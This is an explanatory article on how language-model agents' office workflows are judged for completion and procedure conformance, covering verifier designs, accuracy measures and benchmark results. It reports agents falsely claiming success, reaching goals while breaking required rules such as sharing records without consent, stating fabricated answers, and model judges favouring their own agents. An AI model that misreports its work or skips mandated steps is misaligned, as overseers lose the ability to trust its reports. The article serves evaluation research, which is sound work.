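# Self-assessment by language-model agents: was the workflow finished, and was its procedure followed?

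## Workflows, traces and written procedures

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions, such as clicks and keystrokes, and carries them out on a computer. Companies and hospitals want such agents for routine office work, such as entering an invoice, checking a patient's insurance or cancelling an order. Each run can be judged on whether the agent reached the goal and whether it followed the steps the organisation requires. The judgement is a self-assessment if it comes from the agent itself or from the same model in a separate call.

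These questions are older than language models. Robotic process automation uses software robots that follow hard-coded rules to operate the same screens a clerk would use. People audited those robots by hand, and one company assigned two full-time employees to watch a robot that processed invoices. *Automating the Enterprise with Foundation Models*, a 2024 paper by Wornow, Narayan and colleagues at Stanford, describes that case and proposes that a multimodal model, which reads images as well as text, should audit its own runs to determine when to stop and to support later review.

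### Workflow, procedure, trace

A workflow is a multi-step task with a defined goal. Some workflows are very short. For *WONDERBREAD*, a benchmark of office tasks on websites, Wornow, Narayan and colleagues (2024) had 13 people record themselves doing 598 workflows, which took an average of 7.8 steps and 37 seconds. Others are tedious. Copying the terms of one customer contract into a company's central database can take an analyst 40 minutes. The same workflow can have many runs, and two people rarely do it in exactly the same way.

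A standard operating procedure (SOP) is a written list of the steps by which an organisation wants a workflow done. In its guidance on preparing SOPs, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2001) defines one as a set of written instructions for a routine or repetitive activity. The EPA asks for enough detail that someone with limited experience can reproduce the procedure unsupervised, and notes that inspectors often use SOPs as checklists when they audit. Research on agents sometimes uses the term more loosely. In *WONDERBREAD*, an SOP is a guide that each person wrote about the steps in their own recording. It describes one way to do the task, so a run that departs from it may still be good. A worker who departs from an SOP in the EPA's sense is not doing what the organisation asked for, though they may have a sound reason, such as a case the procedure's writers didn't foresee.

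A trace is the recorded sequence of states and actions from one run:

(s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, aₙ₋₁, sₙ)

Here s₁ is the state of the computer at the start, a₁ is the first action, s₂ is the state after it, and so on up to the final state sₙ. Some papers call the trace a trajectory. When an agent works through a graphical interface, each state in the trace is usually a screenshot. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses screenshots in its definition.

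A screenshot may not show an application's full state. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *VeriCUA* that identical screenshots can hide different application states, and that a screenshot cannot confirm an unsaved edit. Records of actions can also be incomplete. In *LegacyWorld*, Reintjes, Chand and colleagues (2026) worked with screen recordings that highlighted mouse clicks but had no keystroke log, so keyboard shortcuts and off-screen typing could be barely visible or missing. The *WONDERBREAD* recordings are more detailed because they pair the video with a log of every click, keystroke and scroll.

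### Why the screen is often the only view

Agents often have to work from images of the screen because the software has no application programming interface (API), a simpler channel through which one program sends commands to another and reads back data. *CogAgent* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons for building a model that reads screens: standard APIs are often lacking, icons and diagrams and spatial layout are hard to put into words, and even a web page's code can fail to show what some of its elements do. Wornow and colleagues add that many workflows run in desktop or virtualised applications that an outsider can only observe visually. Old systems in healthcare, public administration and accounting are typical. According to Reintjes and colleagues, staff must often operate them by hand, through a graphical interface or a remote desktop, because replacing them is costly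 and risky. *Surfer 2* (2025) likewise treats the graphical interface as the only viable means of control wherever an API is missing.

By contrast, *CLI-Anything* (2026) argues that real applications already contain backends, file formats, command systems and inspectable state, and that the practical work is to expose them to agents. Both positions can be right, because the record exists somewhere even when the agent sees only pixels, so what matters is who has access to it. Reintjes and colleagues tested agents that saw only the screens of a dental-practice program, while the researchers compared copies of its database from before and after each run. A firm that reaches a supplier's system through a remote desktop may be unable to make that comparison.

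### Two questions and four runs

An invented example serves for everything that follows. A company's SOP for entering an invoice into its accounting system has five steps:

- A: open the invoice
- B: match it to the purchase order
- C: enter the amount
- D: enter the due date
- E: save

The goal is to record the invoice in the accounting system with the right amount and due date. A completion check tests whether a run reached that goal, and a conformance check tests whether its steps matched the SOP. The checks are independent, so a run can pass both, only one, or neither. Four invented runs illustrate the four possible combinations.

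| Run | What the agent does | Goal reached? | Procedure followed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | A, B, C, D, E | Yes | Yes |
| Run 2 | A, B, C, D, then stops | No | No |
| Run 3 | A, C, D, E | Yes | No |
| Run 4 | A, B, C, D, then clicks save; the save fails silently and the agent reports success | No | Yes |

Run 2 fails the conformance check only because step E is missing. Its other steps are correct and in order, so a reviewer who looked halfway through would have found nothing wrong. Run 4 passes because the SOP's last step is to click save, and the agent did. It would have failed if that step had been "save, and confirm that the invoice appears in the ledger". A conformance check becomes more like a completion check as the SOP requires more evidence of results.

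Run 3 is the one an organisation is most likely to overlook, because the saved invoice looks fine. Many real runs fail in the same way. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on 47 simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient get care, and used fixed rules to grade outcome and procedure separately. Of 1,974 runs, 921 reached every required outcome, and 254 of those (28%) broke at least one procedural rule. In 164 of the 254, the agent lacked a permission it needed, such as the patient's consent to share records. Claude Opus 5 reached all outcomes in 81.6% of its runs, but only 52.5% of its runs did so without a violation. The cases set rules that any valid route must respect rather than a fixed list of steps, so the 28% does not include harmless changes of order.

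In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) use "corrupt success" for a run that reaches the right end state by breaking mandatory constraints. They estimate that 27–78% of reported successes on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, were corrupt. This estimate is less reliable than the one from *BABA-Bench* because it counts communication faults, such as misstating a policy to the customer, as well as forbidden actions, and because it rests largely on the judgment of GPT-5, one of the three agents tested.

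Papers differ in how they separate the two questions. *WONDERBREAD* counts a run as having followed the SOP only if it also achieved the goal, so Run 4 would fail both checks. Rosset and colleagues separate the questions more sharply, with one score for how well the agent carried out each part of the task and another for whether the user got what they wanted. An agent that finds the right product but is blocked by a login wall before it can add the product to the cart gets full marks for process and none for outcome. However, their process score measures sound execution, so a run could score highly while ignoring a company's own written steps.

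"Goal reached" also needs a definition. Rosset and colleagues ask whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. They assume that this user would accept a price of $5.95 rounded to $6 but not an unrequested warranty in the basket. Reintjes and colleagues use a stricter definition for tasks that change records. The intended change must be present, and nothing else they monitor may have changed unexpectedly. An agent that entered an invoice correctly but also overwrote the supplier's bank details would fail under both definitions.

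### Three judges and their evidence

Three different judges can answer these questions, and they work from different evidence.

The acting agent judges its run from the screens it saw, the actions it issued and its own plan, and it usually gives its verdict in a closing message or a status field. In Run 4 that verdict is a false completion claim, a statement that work is done when it is not. Reintjes and colleagues observed a similar error when an agent added a patient to the dental-practice program. The agent reported success and returned a plausible patient record. It had saved the record, but with the insurance number 4212505 instead of the 1234567890 the task called for. An orderly stop doesn't show that the task was completed correctly either, and *AgentHorizon* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge long computer tasks, distinguishes between the two.

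The model that judges a run from its trace may be a different model from the agent's or the same model in a fresh call. In the second case the verdict is still a self-assessment, though made from the recording rather than from inside the run. The trace is enough to judge Run 2, where no save occurs, and Run 3, where no purchase order ever appears on the screen. Run 4 is harder to judge because its last screenshot can match Run 1's if the program shows no error and doesn't confirm successful saves.

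A verifier that inspects the system looks at what the agent changed. It might query the database, open the exported file or reload the list of invoices, and any of these checks would expose Run 4. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) describes two benchmarks that grade this way. OSWorld uses task-specific scripts to check the resulting files and application states, while WebArena checks an answer, a page location or the state of a website, depending on the task. A model can also do the inspecting. In Wang and colleagues' system, one model selects what to check and another operates the live application to check it. But inspecting the final state does not help with Run 3. The saved invoice is the same as in Run 1, so unless the accounting system keeps its own log of matched purchase orders, the skipped step shows up only in the trace.

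The word "verifier" can blur this distinction. A verifier is a model or program, separate from the acting agent, that judges a run. Rosset and colleagues define theirs as a function of the goal and the trace alone, while other verifiers use both kinds of evidence. The evaluator in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) retrieves saved records of the run and can also inspect the original workspace. For an export task, it checks that the PDF exists and then compares its contents with the source. A verifier's accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what evidence it could inspect.

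### Measuring how good a judge is

Researchers evaluate a judge by comparing its verdicts with a reference they trust more, such as human labels or a scripted check of the system. As a made-up example, suppose a judge reviews 100 runs of the invoice workflow, 60 of which are actually complete. The positive verdict is "judged complete".

| | Judged complete | Judged incomplete | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
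| Complete runs | 54 true positives | 6 false negatives | 60 |
| Unfinished or failed runs | 10 false positives | 30 true negatives | 40 |
| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

Six measures follow from the table.

- **Precision** is the share of "complete" verdicts that are right: 54/64 = 0.84.
- **Recall** is the share of complete runs that the judge recognises: 54/60 = 0.90.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.84 × 0.90 / (0.84 + 0.90) = 0.87.
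- **False positive rate** is the share of unfinished or failed runs that the judge passes as complete: 10/40 = 0.25.
- **False negative rate** is the share of complete runs that the judge rejects: 6/60 = 0.10, which is one minus recall.
- **Cohen's kappa** (κ) is agreement beyond what chance would produce. The judge and the reference agree on 84 runs of 100. If the judge gave out its 64 "complete" verdicts at random, they would agree on 0.64 × 0.60 + 0.36 × 0.40 = 0.528 of the runs. So κ = (0.84 − 0.528) / (1 − 0.528) = 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

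A false positive on Run 4 leaves a supplier unpaid while the accounts appear correct. A false negative on Run 1 may lead the agent to enter the same invoice a second time. In a conformance check, the positive verdict is "judged conforming", so a judge that passes Run 3 has produced a false positive.

F1 can make a poor judge look good because its formula leaves out the 30 true negatives. A judge that called all 100 runs complete without checking them would have a precision of 0.60, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.75. Its false positive rate of 1 and κ of 0 would describe its performance more fairly.

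Precision has a different weakness, which is that it depends on the proportion of runs that are complete. If only 20 of 100 runs were complete, the judge in the table, with the same error rates, would pass 18 complete runs and 20 unfinished or failed ones. Its precision would fall from 0.84 to 0.47.

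## How a model judges completion from screens and actions

The simplest completion judge is a multimodal model that takes the goal and the trace and returns one word, success or failure. A judge's error rates depend on which parts of the trace it sees and on its rules for what counts as evidence, and most of the engineering goes into deciding these two things.

### What each input adds

A judge can receive the goal, the screenshots, the log of actions and the agent's final answer.

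The judge checks a run against the stated goal, so if the judge's copy of the invoice task leaves out the due date, a run that saved the wrong date will pass.

In one early test, a model judging from screenshots agreed with people more often when it saw more of them. He, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *WebVoyager*, had GPT-4V judge 300 runs of a web agent. With only the last screenshot, it agreed with human judges on 75.3% of runs (κ = 0.51). With the whole series, it agreed on 85.3% (κ = 0.70). The share of runs it judged complete also rose, from 47.7% to 58.3%, probably because the evidence of completion often appears on an earlier screen. In Run 1, for example, the program might return to an empty form after the save, leaving the amount and due date visible only in earlier screenshots.

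The action log matters most when the screen doesn't change. Suppose the accounting program shows the same filled-in form before and after a save. The screenshots of Run 1, which saved the invoice, and Run 2, which stopped before saving, would then look alike, and only the logged click on the save button would distinguish them. But a log records what the agent tried to do, so it is misleading in Run 4, where it contains the same click although the save failed.

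A judge needs the agent's final answer when the task is to find something out, such as a delivery date. When the task is to change a record, the answer is only the agent's claim that it made the change. The judge used by He and colleagues has two rules for weighing the answer against the screenshots. It should trust the screenshot if the two contradict each other, and believe the answer if no screenshot mentions what the answer reports. Under these rules the judge passes Run 1, which is correct, and also Run 4, because no screenshot contradicts the agent's report that it saved the invoice.

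Some judges also read the reasoning that the agent wrote at each step. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested a judge built on GPT-4o mini with and without a view of the final page. Its precision was 60.7% without that view, and a screenshot of the page raised it only to 64.5%. The judge apparently relied mostly on the agent's own account, which is the least trustworthy evidence in a case like Run 4.

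Better instructions cannot solve every case. When Runs 1 and 4 look the same on screen and the agent reports success both times, a judge that reads only the trace must give both runs the same verdict. A lenient judge wrongly passes Run 4, and a strict one wrongly rejects Run 1.

### From every screenshot to selected ones

WebVoyager's judge reads the goal, the screenshots and the final answer, but no action log. It explains its reasoning before giving a verdict. Long runs produce more screenshots than the model can handle well, so later users of the method kept only the most recent ones. Rosset and colleagues give a default limit of 30, and *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) used the last 15. These limits exclude an error message that appears only briefly near the start of a long run.

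He and colleagues also built agents on GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, then had each model judge all three agents. Every model gave the highest success rate to the agent built on itself, which is a problem for self-assessment. The two GPT models favored their own agents only slightly. Claude 3 Opus gave its own agent a success rate of 61.6% and the others about 55%, while both GPT models ranked the Claude agent last.

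WebJudge, from Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, was a response to the two weaknesses of the earlier method, too many images and too much trust in the agent's answer. It works in three steps:

1. A model reads the task description and lists its key points, without adding any that the description doesn't state. For the invoice these might be the right amount, the right due date and a saved record.
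2. The model describes each screenshot and scores its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps the screenshots that score 3 or more.
3. The model reads the goal, the key points, the selected screenshots and the action log, and returns its reasoning and a verdict.

Xue and colleagues left the agent's final answer out of WebJudge's input because some agents don't provide one and many of the answers were false. For example, an agent asked to find Nissan and Honda cars for sale near Kentwood, Michigan, said it had found some but listed cars in Wisconsin and California. The researchers identify such false answers as a main reason WebVoyager's judge passed so many failed runs. They also argue that a model's preference for its own work matters less when the model judges mainly screenshots, which no model wrote, though they did not test this.

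Small differences in WebJudge's instructions could change its verdict on Run 4. The general-purpose version counts an action with no visible result as a failure. A judge applying this rule would reject Run 4, and also Run 1 if the program never confirms a save. The only comparable rule in the version for Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on live websites, is that some tasks require a submission or a display of results. A judge using that version could count the click on the save button as a submission and pass both runs.

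Xue and colleagues collected human verdicts on runs by six agents across those 300 tasks. With the model o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs, compared with 78.7% for WebVoyager's method. The difference was larger on longer runs. OpenAI's Operator agent often produced more than 100 screenshots per run. As its runs got longer, WebVoyager's judge agreed with people much less often, while WebJudge's agreement stayed fairly high, even at 80 steps. However, WebJudge needs one model call per screenshot. Using a small model trained to select the screenshots reduced this to two calls to the large model per run, and agreement rose slightly, to 87.0%.

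In *AgentSynth*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave a verifier of the same type a harder test on desktop tasks. They took runs that people had confirmed as successful and slightly altered the results, for instance by saving a file in the wrong folder or under an almost correct name. The verifier passed 12% of these near misses and 94% of runs with harmless changes, such as a resized window. A 12% error rate would matter in an accounts department, where an invoice with one wrong digit is a near miss of this kind.

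### The Universal Verifier step by step

In April 2026, Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft published the Universal Verifier, which selects screenshots separately for each thing the agent had to do. It also reads the full action log and the final answer.

| Design | Screenshots | Action log | Final answer | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | All, or the last ones if there are too many | No | Yes | None beyond the goal |
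| WebJudge | Those most relevant to the task | Yes | No | Key points from the task description |
| Universal Verifier | Those most relevant to each criterion | Yes | Yes | A rubric with points |

The verifier goes from trace to verdict as follows:

1. A model writes a rubric from the goal alone. The rubric is a list of separate criteria, each worth a number of points.
2. A model scores every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion. The scores form a matrix with one row per screenshot and one column per criterion.
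3. For each criterion, the verifier keeps the *k* screenshots with the highest scores. Later screenshots win ties because they show the more recent state.
4. A model writes down what each selected screenshot shows about its criterion.
5. A model checks the rubric against this evidence. It drops criteria whose conditions never arose and notes any assumption that proved false.
6. A model rescores the rubric with the screenshots. It had already scored it once from the action log alone, so a gap between the two scores points to a claim that the screens don't support.
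7. A separate pass looks for changes that the user didn't ask for.
8. A model gives the outcome verdict, success or failure.
9. A model classifies each failure and locates the step where it happened.

Rubrics proved to be the most important part. The researchers estimate that better rubrics alone accounted for about half of the gain in κ during development. In early versions, one call both wrote the rubric and scored the run, and the model tended to write criteria that the agent had already met, so the pipeline now writes the rubric before any step receives the trace.

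Early rubrics also included requirements that the tasks didn't state. One task was to find a concert in Nashville and then look up songs by the performers on Spotify. The old rubric also required ticket prices and web links, so the run scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Without those requirements, it scored 5 out of 6 and passed. Early rubrics also deducted points several times for one mistake. In another task, an agent had to find which member of two boy bands had the longest surname and report his net worth. It picked Timberlake when the answer was Kirkpatrick. The current verifier deducts points for the wrong name, but not again for looking up Timberlake's net worth.

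An invented matrix for Run 1 shows how the selection works. Each screenshot was taken after one step of the procedure, and the scores range from 0 to 10.

| Screenshot | Amount is right | Due date is right | Invoice is saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Invoice open | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 2. Purchase order matched | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Amount entered | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 4. Due date entered | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5. After the click on save | 2 | 2 | 8 |

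With *k* = 2, the verifier would check the amount against screenshots 3 and 4. These show the number the agent typed but not the original invoice, so the model couldn't determine whether the number was right. With *k* = 3, it would have the invoice too. Rosset and colleagues use *k* = 5 in the run they describe in detail, which had 47 screenshots and three criteria and took about 65 model calls to judge.

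The Universal Verifier's rules for weighing evidence are nearly the reverse of those for WebVoyager's judge. It treats any statement with no basis in the trace as a fabrication and fails the run. It also fails an agent that never looked at everything it needed to, or that contradicts the screen. In one of the published examples, an agent reported that a captioning model improved a standard score by 6.2%, while the abstract on its screen gave the figure as 2.8%, a discrepancy a human reviewer could easily miss. The verifier accepts some conclusions from absence. For example, an agent may report that a business has no online booking if no page it visited shows a booking button and there is no common knowledge to the contrary. Under these rules, Run 4 would probably fail because no screenshot shows a saved invoice, and so would a version of Run 1 with no confirmation on screen.

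The side-effect pass exists because a rubric cannot list everything that might go wrong. In one case, the user wanted to compare delivery times for a car part at two shops, and the agent also put the part in the cart. In the invoice example, this pass could catch an overwritten bank account number if the change appeared in a screenshot.

The process score is the share of available points that the agent earned:

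process score = Σ points earned / Σ points available

Both sums cover only the criteria that apply. One task was to find the price of a window seat on a direct flight from Singapore to Langkawi. The agent earned 2 of 2 points for running the search, 7 of 7 for checking that direct flights existed and 1 of 4 for reporting the seat price. Its score was 10/13, or 0.77. If there had been no direct flights, the third criterion would not have applied and the score would have been 9/9. When the researchers need a yes-or-no result, they count a score of 0.8 or more as a pass.

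### Agreement with human labels

The first large test of such judges was AgentRewardBench in 2025. Lù and colleagues had six experts label 1,302 runs by four models on five web benchmarks, and then tested 12 model judges. The most precise judge, built on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. Precision was low partly because the experts had marked only about 27% of the runs as successful. At that rate, the GPT-4o judge's figures imply that it passed roughly one failed run in seven. The benchmarks' own scripted checks were more precise, at 83.8%, but they recognised only 55.9% of the successful runs, often because an agent had found a valid solution that the script's author hadn't foreseen.

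Rosset and colleagues built CUAVerifierBench from runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. Their own staff labelled 140 runs. Annotators hired through the company Browserbase labelled another 106, with at least two people per run. The table gives the results for the outcome verdict, where "FP" is the false positive rate and "FN" is the false negative rate.

| Judge | Model | κ (140 runs) | FP | FN | κ (106 runs) | FP | FN |
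|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

The Universal Verifier almost never passes a failed run, but it rejects nearly a third of complete ones. If it checked an agent that enters invoices, few suppliers would go unpaid, but staff would recheck many invoices that the agent had entered correctly.

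The GPT-5.2 rows for the older judges are a check on whether the new verifier does better only because it uses a better model. With GPT-5.2, the older judges had fewer false positives but more false negatives on both sets. On the 140 runs, WebJudge became so strict that its κ fell from 0.44 to 0.33. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the new verifier's advantage comes from its design.

Their other tests support this only in part. They ran the Universal Verifier with older models on the 140 runs. With GPT-4o, its κ was 0.53, compared with 0.31 for WebVoyager's judge using the same model. With o4-mini, it was 0.59, compared with 0.44 for WebJudge. So the design improves agreement. But the false positive rate was 0.36 with GPT-4o and 0.15 with o4-mini, so the near-zero rate depended on both the design and the stronger model.

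The figures for the 140 runs are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the same runs to develop the verifier over 32 rounds of experiments. The 106 external runs are a better test in that respect, but their κ of 0.58 is based on labels that the annotators gave after reading the verifier's verdict. Against the labels they gave beforehand, κ was 0.39 and the false negative rate was 0.62.

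### When the annotators disagree

People who judge the same run often reach different verdicts. The two annotators for each external run agreed on the outcome 79.6% of the time (κ = 0.57) before they saw the verifier's output. They agreed less on process, with κ between 0.36 and 0.45 depending on how the researchers measured it. Agreement was higher in other studies, such as Lù and colleagues', where two annotators gave the same verdict on 89.3% of the runs they both labelled.

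Rosset and colleagues say that their verifier agrees with humans as often as humans agree with each other. The raw percentages support this even on the blind labels, where the verifier agreed with humans 79% of the time and humans agreed with each other 79.6% of the time. But κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.39 between the verifier and humans and 0.57 between humans. The correction matters because the annotators judged most of the runs to be failures, so a verifier that rejected nearly everything would often agree with them by chance.

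Disagreement between annotators limits how well any accuracy figure can measure a judge's performance. If every run has a correct label and annotators make errors independently at the same rate, agreement of 79.6% would mean that each annotator is wrong on about 11.5% of runs. A perfect judge would appear to be wrong equally often when scored against one annotator's labels. Majority votes and a third annotator reduce this noise but don't remove it.

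Some disagreements can't be attributed to error, because the goal doesn't specify what counts as success. In one of the researchers' examples, the user asks where the NeurIPS 2025 conference is taking place, and it is unclear whether an answer that omits the secondary venue in Mexico City is acceptable. In another, a user asks for a table through one booking site and gets it through another. Such runs have no correct label until someone decides how strict the standard is. An expert who applied the Microsoft guidelines to 30 runs that AgentRewardBench lists as successes judged 8 of them failures. Invoices are easier to judge because a company can define a correct entry in advance.

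### Old benchmark scores under a stricter judge

Rosset and colleagues also used the Universal Verifier to rescore runs on three benchmarks that come with their own judges. The table shows the percentage of runs that each judge passed.

| Benchmark | Fara-7B, own judge | Fara-7B, Universal Verifier | GPT-5, own judge | GPT-5, Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 74.6 | 37.9 | 90.6 | 71.0 |
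| Online-Mind2Web | 32.2 | 15.8 | 62.0 | 48.6 |
| WebTailBench | 39.6 | 23.2 | 62.5 | 39.9 |

Fara-7B's score on WebVoyager fell by about half under the verifier, from 74.6% to 37.9%. The lower score is probably an underestimate, since the verifier rejects many complete runs. If it accepted 69% of complete runs and 8% of incomplete ones here, as it did on the 106 external runs, the true success rate *p* would satisfy 0.69*p* + 0.08(1 − *p*) = 0.379. This gives about 49%, still far below the original score.

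The same calculation fails for GPT-5. A verifier that rejects 31% of complete runs can't pass more than 69% of any batch, yet this one passed 71.0% of GPT-5's runs on WebVoyager, so its false negative rate must have been lower on those runs. CUAVerifierBench contains only runs by Fara-7B, and the error rates measured on it evidently don't carry over to every agent. A company that wants to rely on such a judge needs to measure the judge's error rates on the company's own agent and workflows.

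### Judges trained for the task

All three designs prompt a general-purpose model. Developers can instead train a reward model to score runs, then use the scores to select training examples or reward an agent during training. Several benchmarks now test models in this role, though they don't all test the same skill. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) has judges choose the better of two runs, and a judge can choose correctly even when both runs failed. *OSReward* (2026) tests verdicts on single runs and found that even the best models tend to judge failed runs successful.

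The Youtu-Agent Team built *CUARewardBench* (2025) from 272 desktop runs, about half of them successful. The team had people label the runs even though scripted checks were available, and counted harmful side effects as failures. Models trained to operate computers were worse judges than general models, and most could not follow the judging instructions. Of the 53 errors the team analysed, 35.8% came from faulty reasoning and 30.2% from misreading the screen.

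Their remedy was to ask models the question in several different ways and require a unanimous vote. This method was right 89.8% of the time when it called a run successful and 93.3% of the time when it called a run failed. Both percentages are shares of the method's verdicts, so they don't measure what share of the successful runs it recognised.

In *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge that reads only the instruction and a video of the run, with one frame per step. Because it doesn't use the agent's action log, reasoning or final answer, it can judge any agent, however it works. To fit long videos into memory, the system discards large uniform areas of each frame and areas that haven't changed since an earlier frame. The judge also marks the stretch of video where the first error occurs. Without a log, however, it couldn't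 distinguish Run 1 from Run 2 if a save left the screen unchanged.

On a test set of 789 runs, half of them successful, the larger version of the model was 84.7% accurate, compared with 75.0% for GPT-5.2. Both had a precision of about 83%. The gain came from recall, which was 87.7% for the trained model and 66.5% for GPT-5.2.

Song and colleagues attribute much of their result to using the whole video instead of a few screenshots, but training seems to have mattered more. On recordings of people using Ubuntu, the untrained base model was 58.5% accurate with the first and last screenshots and an action history, and 69.0% accurate with the video. Training raised accuracy with the video to 84.0%. On Mac and Windows recordings, the untrained model was less accurate with the video (66.5%) than with the two screenshots (78.2%). The published figures imply that these two tests contained different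 shares of successful runs, so the comparison is rough.

The trained model's advantage also depends on where the failed examples came from. Most of the human recordings show successful work, so the researchers created failures by pairing successful recordings with instructions they didn't fulfil. The model learned from many such pairs and did best on test examples made the same way. On runs by real agents, where the failures occurred naturally, its accuracy was 82.5%. The general-purpose model GPT-5.2 did equally well, and two others, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Seed-2.0 Pro, did slightly better.

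## Cutting traces short to make negative examples

To measure a judge's false positive rate, researchers need failed runs, and recordings of people at work contain few. The *WONDERBREAD* recordings contain none. Wornow and colleagues dropped tasks that were impossible or too vague to have one right answer, and they told their annotators to act as expert users, rehearse each task, and start again if they made a mistake while recording. In the original WebArena study, which supplied the tasks, people without this preparation completed 78% of them.

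A judge that called every run complete would never be wrong on a dataset of only successful runs. Researchers therefore have to create failed examples, and the easiest way is to delete the end of a successful recording.

### How a cut works

A researcher takes the trace of a successful run with *n* states, picks a random number *k* smaller than *n*, and keeps only the part up to state sₖ:

(s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, aₖ₋₁, sₖ), where k < n

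The full trace gets the label "complete" and the truncated trace "incomplete", without anyone having to watch the recordings or run an agent. The two traces also have the same goal and application, so a judge can't tell them apart by the wording of the task or the program on the screen.

Run 1 from the invoice example has five actions and therefore six states. A cut at *k* = 5 removes only the save, which makes the trace identical to Run 2. A cut at *k* = 3 also removes the amount and the due date, and a cut at *k* = 1 leaves only the opening screen. If every value of *k* is equally likely, a cut has a one-in-five chance of producing Run 2.

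### ECLAIR: 30 workflows

Wornow and colleagues used this method in their 2024 work on ECLAIR, a prototype in which a multimodal model learns a workflow from a demonstration, carries it out and checks the result. They chose 30 workflows from WebArena's copies of GitLab, a site for software projects, and of an online shop's administration pages. An earlier GPT-4 agent had failed at all 30. People recorded themselves doing the workflows. GPT-4 then read the goal and a full or truncated trace, and judged whether the workflow was complete. Its precision was 0.90, recall 0.84 and F1 0.87.

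GPT-4 judged recordings of people in this experiment, which the paper presents as a test of self-monitoring. The result doesn't show how well GPT-4 would judge its own runs, which contain different mistakes and often end with a claim of success.

Two further tests concerned single steps. In one, GPT-4 had to judge whether an action had taken effect. Typing has no effect, for example, if the agent hasn't first clicked on a text field. Each positive example was a screen, an action and the screen that followed. For the negatives, the researchers replaced the second screen with a copy of the first, so that the action appeared to do nothing. They used three negatives for each positive. GPT-4 reached a precision of 0.95, a recall of 0.85 and an F1 of 0.90. At that ratio, these figures imply that it wrongly judged only about 1.5% of the negatives to have taken effect.

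This test was easier than it sounds, because a few lines of code that compare two images would catch every negative. The test included no failed actions that changed the screen, although real failed actions often change it, for instance when a click lands on the wrong button and opens the wrong menu.

The other test asked whether an action was possible on a given screen. The researchers wrote a condition for each action, such as that a button must be visible and not disabled before it can be clicked. A positive example paired the condition with the screen just before the action, and a negative example paired it with a random earlier screen. GPT-4 did poorly, with a precision of 0.67, a recall of 0.36 and an F1 of 0.47. Wornow and colleagues suggest that still images don't show some of the evidence, such as a blinking cursor.

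Some of these negatives may also have been mislabeled. In the invoice workflow, the save button could be visible and active from the moment the form opens, so the condition for clicking it would hold on the earlier screens too. Such errors could lower the precision, but they can't explain the low recall. GPT-4 rejected 64% of the positive examples, and in each of those a person had then performed the action from the same screen GPT-4 was shown.

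### WONDERBREAD: 162 workflows and three models

*WONDERBREAD*, by the same group, repeated the completion test on a larger scale. The dataset has 2,928 recordings of 598 workflows, and the researchers evaluated models on 162 of them. The judge received the goal, the screenshots and the actions between them, and reasoned step by step before it answered. In one version of the test, it also received the SOP.

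| Judge | SOP given? | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4 | No | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Gemini Pro 1 | Yes | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Gemini Pro 1 | No | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Yes | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | No | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

The SOP raised GPT-4's recall more than its other scores. Each SOP in this dataset describes one person's recording, so a judge that has it can look for the last written step in the trace. This works well for detecting truncation, but it would work less well on a run that took another route to the goal or performed the last step after getting an earlier one wrong.

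The other two models labelled most complete recordings as incomplete. Gemini Pro 1 was rarely wrong when it labelled a recording complete, but it identified only about a quarter of the complete ones. Giving Claude 3 Sonnet the SOP lowered both its precision and its recall. All three models date from 2023 or early 2024, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The test's design matters more because later work still uses it.

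### Why F1 needs the share of complete traces

Both papers say that "some" of their traces were truncated, but neither reports how many. Without that number, an F1 of 0.87 or 0.90 is hard to interpret.

Suppose a share *p* of the traces is complete, and a judge answers "complete" every time without looking. Its precision is *p* and its recall is 1, so

F1 = 2 × *p* × 1 / (*p* + 1) = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

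This baseline, which doesn't look at the traces, scores 0.67 when half of them are complete and 0.89 when 80% are. ECLAIR's 0.87 would be a good result in the first case and slightly below the baseline in the second.

The share also determines what a given precision *P* and recall *R* imply about false positives:

false positive rate = *R* × (1 − *P*)/*P* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

| Share of complete traces | F1 of a judge that always answers "complete" | Implied false positive rate, GPT-4 in ECLAIR | Implied false positive rate, GPT-4 with SOP in *WONDERBREAD* |
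|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.40 | 3% | 4% |
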